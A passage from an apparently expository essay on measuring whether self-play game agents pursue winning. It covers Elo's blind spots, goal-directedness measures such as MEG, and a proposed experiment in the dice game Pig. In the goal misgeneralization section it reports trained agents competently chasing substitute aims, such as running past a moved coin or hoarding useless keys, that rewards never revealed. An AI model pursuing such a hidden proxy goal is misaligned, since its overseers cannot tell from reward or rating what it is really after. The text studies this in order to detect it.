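Here b is the width of the board, c sets the weight of the term, and f is a curve that rises from −1 to +1 and flattens out at both ends. KataGo resets x₀ before each search to the margin its network expects. With c = 0.5, the value the paper uses to illustrate the formula, any win is worth more than 0.5 and any loss less than −0.5, so every win counts for more than every loss. The search will still choose a move with a slightly lower chance of winning if the move is expected to gain enough extra points.

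Two agents with different aims can have the same rating. Suppose the choice above arises in 10% of games, and the agent that maximises its margin is slightly better at the rest of the game. The other agent wins 90% of the games with the choice and 50% of the others, or 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54% overall. The margin-maximiser wins 60% and 53.3% respectively, also 54% overall. If they play the same opponents equally often, Elo gives them equal ratings.

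A very high rating is some evidence that an agent doesn't aim only to maximize its margin of victory. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) reports limitations of training Go agents directly on the score difference. One suggested reason is that a single point can change the winner, which makes training unstable. But a high rating can't rule out an objective that combines winning with margin, since KataGo is very strong and its objective includes both.

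An agent can also earn a high rating without pursuing any objective. If the pool contains only one predictable opponent, the agent can win by replaying one memorized sequence of moves. Few pools are this easy to beat, but an agent's learned behavior may still suit the opponents it has faced better than it suits the game as a whole.

### Competent agents that pursue the wrong aim

Experiments outside self-play have produced skilled agents that pursue something other than their reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games and then changed where the reward was. In CoinRun, the agent crosses a level full of obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally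 ignoring the coin. Training rewards could not have revealed this, because running to the end earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

Their other experiments gave similar results:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
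- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

The keys example is the closest parallel to a board game. Capturing pieces usually helps a chess player win, so an agent could learn to value captures for their own sake, and its rating would rise as it got better at capturing.

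Varying the training levels can correct an agent's objective. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level. In the cheese experiment, however, agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

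Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that rare conflicts between the intended aim and a substitute may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the substitute. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the two aims conflict in a fraction α of training situations, an agent that always follows the substitute loses at most α in average reward. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than ε. In a two-player game, if the aims conflicted in one game in a thousand and the agent lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, or less than one Elo point near an even score.

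Their remedy is an adversary that picks the training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They prove that an agent trained almost perfectly against this adversary can't fail badly by following a substitute aim. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind produced more robust agents than training on random levels did, but the agents sometimes still learned a substitute aim. The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual situations, which is safe to assume in chess or Go, but ordinary self-play has no adversary that picks situations this way.

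Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how agents' goals change when training has several stages. Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and some then trained on a second object. Afterwards, the researchers showed each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first. They fitted Elo scores to these choices, counting the object reached first as the winner.

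Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between most of these objects. But their preferences did not always match what the latest training rewarded. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly.

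If the same happens in self-play, habits learned against early opponents could persist long after those opponents stop mattering. This evidence is indirect, because Brown and Young changed which object they rewarded between stages, whereas self-play always rewards winning.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" reacts to its immediate surroundings according to fixed rules, while an "agent" chooses actions that lead to a goal, with occasional mistakes. The calculation has three steps:

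1. Calculate the probability of the observed actions under every possible device, and take a weighted average. Call it D.
2. Do the same for every possible goal. Call it G.
3. Give the two explanations equal chances at the start. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then G/(D + G).

The test used a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. The table gives −ln D for the device explanation and −ln G for the goal-directed one, and the lower value indicates the better explanation.

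| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |

The last result depends on allowing the goal to change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent figure is 92.1, and the system looks like a device. An evaluator could make the same comparison on a series of checkpoints by fitting their choices once with a fixed goal and once with a goal that may change. If the second fit is much better, even after the penalty for its extra flexibility, the goal isn't stable.

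Langosco and colleagues applied the method to their own grid world. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent both to a policy that kept going to the goal's old location and to one that found the goal wherever it was. It assigned 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere. The method can therefore separate purposeful behaviour from memorised behaviour, but a high score doesn't mean that the agent has the intended goal.

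The result also depends on which devices and goals are included. Orseau and colleagues considered only four goals, and they did not run the calculation on AlphaGo. Comparing only "wants to win" with a list of weights would leave out "wants to win by as much as possible", which is just as short.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score for how well a given aim predicts an agent's choices. They call it maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with k options, it works like this:

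1. Choose a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
2. Model an agent that pursues U imperfectly. It chooses option d with a probability proportional to e^(β × Q(d)), where Q(d) is the expected utility of d. When β is 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more often.
3. Find the β that best predicts the real agent's choices.
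4. Take the average log-probability that this model gives to the real choices, and subtract that of a random guess:

MEG = (average of ln q(d)) − ln(1/k), where q(d) is the model's probability for the option chosen.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does the same, and the average log-probability it gives the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. With several decisions, the scores are added together, and Q also takes later decisions into account.

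Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for an outcome it can't influence. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the best β is then negative. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent plays to win should therefore also report the sign of β.

In rock-paper-scissors with Run A's payoffs, MEG for winning depends heavily on the test:

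| Player | Opponent always plays rock | Opponent varies, and the player sees its choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays paper | 1.10 | 0 |
| Always plays the counter | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Plays each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper looks as goal-directed as possible under maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) when the opponent always plays rock. When opponents are equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors, the same policy turns out to be a habit. Playing all three moves with equal probability scores 0 in both tests, although it is the equilibrium strategy of the ordinary game. MEG is therefore poorly suited to games in which good players must randomise, and better suited to games like chess.

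MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid world where the agent tries to reach a target without falling off a cliff. They made an optimal agent act randomly for a share of its steps, from 10% to 90%, and its MEG fell towards 0 as the share rose. They then kept the agent optimal but made the target larger, and its MEG for the real reward also fell. When a goal is easy to reach, many policies reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. By the same reasoning, a rating gained against weak opponents is weaker evidence of an aim to win than one gained against strong opponents.

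MEG takes a lot of computation in large environments, and its value depends on which outcomes the evaluator considers and which situations the agent meets. Two agents that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the game in different positions and receive very different scores. Checkpoints of a self-play run visit different positions as their style changes, so an evaluator should test them all on the same positions.

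### Capability and aim

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate how capable a language model is from how hard it tries, by comparing its performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than random scores 0. A weak system can therefore be fully goal-directed. A rating can't separate capability from effort, so a checkpoint with a higher rating may be more capable without trying any harder to win than the previous one.

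*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such score is objective, because it measures only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. That is a good reason not to treat a MEG of 0.19 as a fact about the mouse alone. But an evaluator can still apply one model to twenty checkpoints and check whether the fit changes.

A brief search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that applies these measures to self-play agents or follows them across checkpoints. Recent work has focused on language models. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures how often a language model moving through a grid takes a step that an optimal player could have taken. The closest published experiment is probably Brown and Young's, which measures preferences after the first and second stages of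 training, but for an agent alone in a maze.

### An experiment that would test the claim

The dice game Pig would suit a first experiment. On each turn, a player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the points until they either stop and keep that turn's points or roll a 1 and lose them. The first player to reach 100 wins. The game is small enough for a program to calculate the exact chance of winning after every choice, and the dice create situations in which the best choice depends on the player's aim.

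Suppose a player has banked 60 points and has 30 more in the current turn, and the opponent has 99. Stopping keeps the 30 points, while one more roll leaves an average of 28.3, so a player who maximises points per turn stops. But if the player stops, the opponent wins on the next roll with probability 5/6, and the player's chance of winning is about 11%. Rolling until the total reaches 100 wins about 60% of the time.

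The experiment would run as follows:

1. Train several independent self-play runs. Vary the winning total between games, give it to the network as an input, and keep some totals out of training.
2. Freeze 20 checkpoints from each run and compute their ratings from a full round robin.
3. List the rival explanations before looking at the results. They should include winning, maximising points per turn, and a device that always stops at a fixed number of points.
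4. Choose a few hundred positions in which the explanations favour different choices. Add control positions in which they agree.
5. Test every checkpoint on the same positions, against frozen opponents from its own run, from other runs, and from a group with unusual styles, such as very cautious and very reckless players.
6. Repeat the test with the winning totals left out of training.
7. For each checkpoint, calculate MEG per decision for each aim, and the probability of its choices under the device.

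The network has to receive the winning total as an input, because an agent can't adapt to a change it can't observe. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* reports that AlphaGo-type programs trained with a fixed bonus of 7.5 points for White can't be used with a bonus of 6.5. This failure doesn't show that they lack an aim to win, since their input doesn't indicate that the bonus has changed.

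| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Winning is the best explanation at every checkpoint and in every test | The aim is stable |
| Winning explains the choices against familiar opponents only | The agent has habits that fit its pool |
| Points per turn is the best explanation throughout | The aim is stable, but it isn't winning |
| The best explanation changes while the rating rises | The aim changes during training |
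| The fit to winning stays constant while the rating rises | The agent becomes more capable, but doesn't pursue winning more |

The test needs far less data than a precise rating does. Suppose that in a given kind of position, an agent trying to win would roll again 80% of the time, an agent with the rival aim would do so 20% of the time, and the checkpoint does so 80% of the time. Each independent position then adds an average of 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83, to the log-odds in favour of winning as the aim. At that rate, ten positions give odds of about 4,000 to 1.

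An early network may choose moves almost at random and get a MEG near 0 for every aim, which would mean only that it can't yet play. A checkpoint that also fails the control positions lacks skill, so its results aren't evidence about its aim.

A result in Pig would not settle the question for Go. No program can calculate exact winning chances on a full-size Go board, so the evaluator would have to estimate them with a strong Go program, which may misjudge the same positions as the agent. Programs that search also need two tests, one of the network alone and one of the complete program, because developers write an explicit objective into the search, but the search relies on the network's estimates of who is winning. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that estimates future reward assigned high value to the end of the level and not to the coin. A search that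 maximised those estimates would have steered the agent to the end of the level, even if its developers had meant it to collect the coin.
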